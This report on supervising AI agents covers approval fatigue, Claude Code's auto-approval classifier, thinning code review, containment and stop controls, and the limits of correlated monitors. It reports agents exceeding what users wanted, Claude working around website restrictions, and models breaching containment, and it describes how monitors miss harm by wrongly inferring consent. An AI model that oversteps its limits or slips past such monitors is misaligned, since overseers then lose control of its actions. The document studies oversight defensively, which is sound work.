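A person who has to approve each action is interrupted all day and often can't tell from the request whether the action is safe. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent created it ten minutes ago and disastrous if it holds the only copy of the customer records, but the two requests may look identical. The person can ask the agent to explain, but then has to rely on the same agent they are supposed to be checking. If the agent has confused two folders, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake.

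Suppose an agent sends 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check properly. Checking them all takes 100 minutes a day, or five hours for someone who runs three agents. A developer with one agent and only 20 minutes to spare must either cut the checking to six seconds per request or cut the number of requests to 40.

### How often people say yes

People seem to check less when left to themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

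A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Some may have rejected a plan because they preferred a different approach, but they were at least reading the plans.

Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did a programming task with Claude Code. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

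The testers had no code of their own to lose, so a developer at work might be more careful. People who got through 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the decline. Anthropic was about to replace these requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to publish a low figure. Still, real users would have to be several times as alert as the testers to catch half of such commands.

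### Automatic approval

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions have used automatic approval by default. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits and restore earlier versions. An AI classifier allows or blocks every other action.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and is set to block when in doubt, so it stops 8.5% of harmless actions. The model then reasons more carefully about the actions the filter stopped, which cuts false alarms to 0.4%, or fewer than one a day if the agent takes 200 harmless actions daily. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

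In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that automatic approval is a big improvement for people who had switched the checks off, but arguably worse for anyone who was reviewing every action carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

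In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier can only infer what the user meant, so asking them "Did you want me to overwrite the shared history?" would be a better use of 30 seconds of their time than showing them the raw command.

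Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. The classifier did worse when the researchers included those explanations along with the results of the agent's commands. A person who supervises an agent normally reads both the explanations and the results.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of the harm.

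### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Users have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, following its changing plan, and remembering what it has already done. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they also get less practice as the machine improves.

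Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns automation bias and deskilling with other kinds of AI. The work they cite on agents is newer and more limited. Experienced developers who supervised programming agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users describe supervising agents as stultifying. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI, though writing essays is very different from supervising an agent. Nobody has yet followed a group of supervisors for years to see how much worse they get.

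The paper's most original argument is about training. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make the next user less careful, so the next approvals are even less informative. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval no longer reflects whether the action was right. The argument is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possible loop and doesn't measure it in a deployed agent.

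Mitchell and colleagues propose changes of six kinds:

- **Friction at important moments.** Users record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"
- **Fewer, better requests.** The organisation sets limits within which the agent can act freely, software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the agent presents related actions together.
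- **Monitoring of the reviewers.** The organisation looks for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and plants known errors to see who catches them.
- **Practice.** People regularly do the underlying task without AI and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping.
- **Breaks and rotation.** Nobody supervises for too long, and several people share long tasks.
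- **Separate roles.** The reviewer has the right expertise, doesn't benefit from approving the output, and has no target that rewards speed.

Several of these proposals would add to the workload. If a developer gets 200 requests a day and each includes a probing question that takes two minutes to answer, supervision takes nearly seven hours a day, so adding friction makes sense only after the number of requests has fallen substantially. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. They haven't tested the proposals together.

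They also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise while the plan is still running. The difference is real, but Claude Code's users did adapt, by writing rules that let whole classes of command run without asking them. Nearly half of those who used it from the command line had done so by June 2026, and most of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

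### When output doubles

Reviewers can also fall behind when they check finished work instead of individual actions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

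The company's total output of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. AI reviewers filled the gap:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The share of changes that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Each human reviewer was handling twice as many changes as before, mostly by approving more of them without comment.

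Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. But this is a poor measure of review quality, because a change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. It leaves out security holes that nobody has found and code that works but that nobody will understand in two years. Much of the human review may have been adding little, in which case the company lost nothing by dropping it. But if AI also wrote better code than the developers used to, review could have got worse without any effect on reverts.

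Even if a company consistently reverts 2% of its changes, tripling the changes triples the reverts, and customers are affected by the number of faults rather than the percentage. The researchers estimated that bug fixes per developer at the company in the study grew 2.6-fold, while changes overall grew 1.8-fold. They couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

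He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out slower damage. That seems right. They also consider the company close to a best case for AI, because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

Review is thinning at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen by more than half, even on changes with no sign of AI. Some reviewers do seem to work harder on AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went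 through 11.8% more rounds. That analysis includes only changes that somebody reviewed, so it is compatible with people reviewing a smaller share of AI-written changes.

### Containment and stop controls

If people can't check every action an agent takes, its developer can limit what it is able to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude had taken unwanted actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction to get data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, rather than assign people to approve each form.

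*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic had already added to its tests to look for attempts to escape the test environment. If the classifier finds one, it blocks the action and ends the task, and only then alerts a person.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different protections for research, use by its own staff and public release. In research, the main protection is containment. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

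OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a stop control that backs up the containment and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. AI monitors inspect a model's reasoning and actions, and either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. The system then refuses a stopped job's next request for model output. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the system refuses all requests until it is working again. OpenAI had reason to guard against failure, because an earlier kill switch had failed in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

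An agent that takes one action a second can take 35 more in the 35 seconds the system needs to stop it, and 100 such agents can take 3,500. Those 35 seconds start only once a person or monitor has decided to intervene. If a person needs five minutes to notice and understand an alert, the total is 335 seconds, and an instant switch would save only about a tenth of that. For fast-moving harm, the monitor therefore has to be able to pause the job by itself, and a person can decide afterwards whether to restart it. Knight Capital's staff would have been much better off with that arrangement. However, a pause can't recall messages the agent has already sent.

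Containment works even if nobody is paying attention, but only while its boundaries hold. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack its containment boundaries and that they found ways through, including new routes to the internet. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training. Containment is also much easier in a laboratory than in a customer's office. An agent that books travel or answers email is useless without access to the outside world, so somebody still has to decide which of its actions need human involvement.

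### Four ways to spend twenty minutes

Suppose the agent with 200 actions a day is working on four tasks, and its supervisor has 20 minutes. The supervisor could spend them in any of these ways:

| Design | What 20 minutes allows | Most likely to catch | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 6 seconds for each of 200 actions | A command that looks wrong on its face | Anything that depends on context |
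| Approve the plan | 5 minutes for each of 4 plans | A misunderstood goal | Steps that depart from the plan |
| Approve irreversible steps | 2 minutes for each of 10 steps | A mistaken payment or deletion | Harm from steps that looked reversible |
| Audit afterwards | 2 minutes for each of 10 random actions | A fault that keeps recurring | A single disaster |

Having a person approve each action is probably the weakest form of supervision in practice, though it looks the strictest. It makes sense for a short task on something valuable, where the agent may make only a dozen requests and the person is following closely.

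People know better than the agent what they want done, and approving the plan uses that knowledge. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take the opportunity to object. But a plan describes what the agent intends to do, and circumstances change. An agent with a sensible plan to cancel a user's job may find several jobs with similar names and cancel a colleague's. Plan approval therefore needs a way to detect when the agent departs from the plan.

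A person who approves only irreversible steps can spend 20 times as long on each one as a person who approves every step. The cost threshold for handing over single cases also supports this approach, since a large possible loss justifies more of a person's time. But irreversible steps can be hard to recognise. Sending code to a store is routine if the store is private, but may permanently leak a company's secrets if it is public. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether the destination is public before classifying the step. Steps that are each reversible can also have a combined effect that nobody can undo.

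Auditing afterwards never slows the agent down, but it finds problems late. Suppose two of the agent's 200 daily actions have the same fault. A supervisor who audits 10 actions a day will find a faulty one about every ten days on average, by which time the agent will have repeated the fault about 20 times. Anthropic found the last of its four cybersecurity incidents in August 2026, although it had happened in January. But auditing is the only one of the four designs that shows how often the agent goes wrong in actions nobody thought to question.

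For most long tasks, it seems best to combine the last three designs, with containment around them. Many developers are moving towards less human involvement than that. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined 50 published "loops", which are reusable instructions that tell an agent when to start, how to check its own work and when to stop. Thirty-five relied mainly on automatic checks such as tests or fixed rules, 11 on an AI judge, and only one on a person's approval. The loops come from a small public catalogue, so they show what enthusiasts share rather than how most companies work.

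### AI monitors that report to people

An AI monitor can read everything an agent does and doesn't get tired. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would need more than 75 working years.

The obvious objection is that a monitor may share the agent's blind spots, just as two programs trained on similar scans may miss the same tumour. If an agent wrongly infers that it has permission to delete something, its monitor may make the same mistake. Most of the classifier's misses were of this kind.

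Adding more monitors of the same type helps less than one might expect. Let *s* be the share of harmful actions that every such monitor misses, and *m* the chance that any one monitor misses one of the rest. If their other mistakes are unrelated, *k* monitors together miss

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*ᵏ

Suppose all monitors miss the same 10% of harmful actions, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. One monitor then misses 19% of harmful actions, two together miss 10.9%, and three miss 10.1%. Adding more monitors of this kind can't bring the rate below 10%. That requires a check that fails for different reasons, such as a fixed rule, a model with a different training history, or a person.

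People may not differ from automated monitors as much as the objection assumes. In the experiment, the 1,053 testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to spot too. Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped six more commands than the classifier alone. A person who knew the project might have caught more, but someone who sees only the same few lines of text as the monitor provides little independent check.

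Developers can make monitors less dependent on the agent by hiding the agent's explanations from them or, as Macedo recommends, by having a different model do the judging. Anthropic also lists actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user seems to have said. Outside testers help too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases, and Anthropic used the results to reduce the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

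A monitor that reports to people can also overload them, which is the problem it was meant to solve. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor has the classifier's error rates on real work. It would catch 83 of the 100 and raise about 4,000 false alarms. Only one alarm in 49 would be real, and checking all the alarms at 30 seconds each would take 34 hours a day. This is a good reason to send most blocked actions back to the agent for another attempt, and to alert a person only about repeated attempts or the most serious ones.

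The other 17 dangerous actions go ahead without an alarm. If a reviewer spends all of each working day checking 1,000 randomly chosen actions that the monitor allowed, they will find one of the 17 about once every two months. Random checks are therefore too slow for failures this rare. The company would learn more by planting 100 dangerous requests that can't run, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many get past the monitor and how many get past the people who review its alarms.
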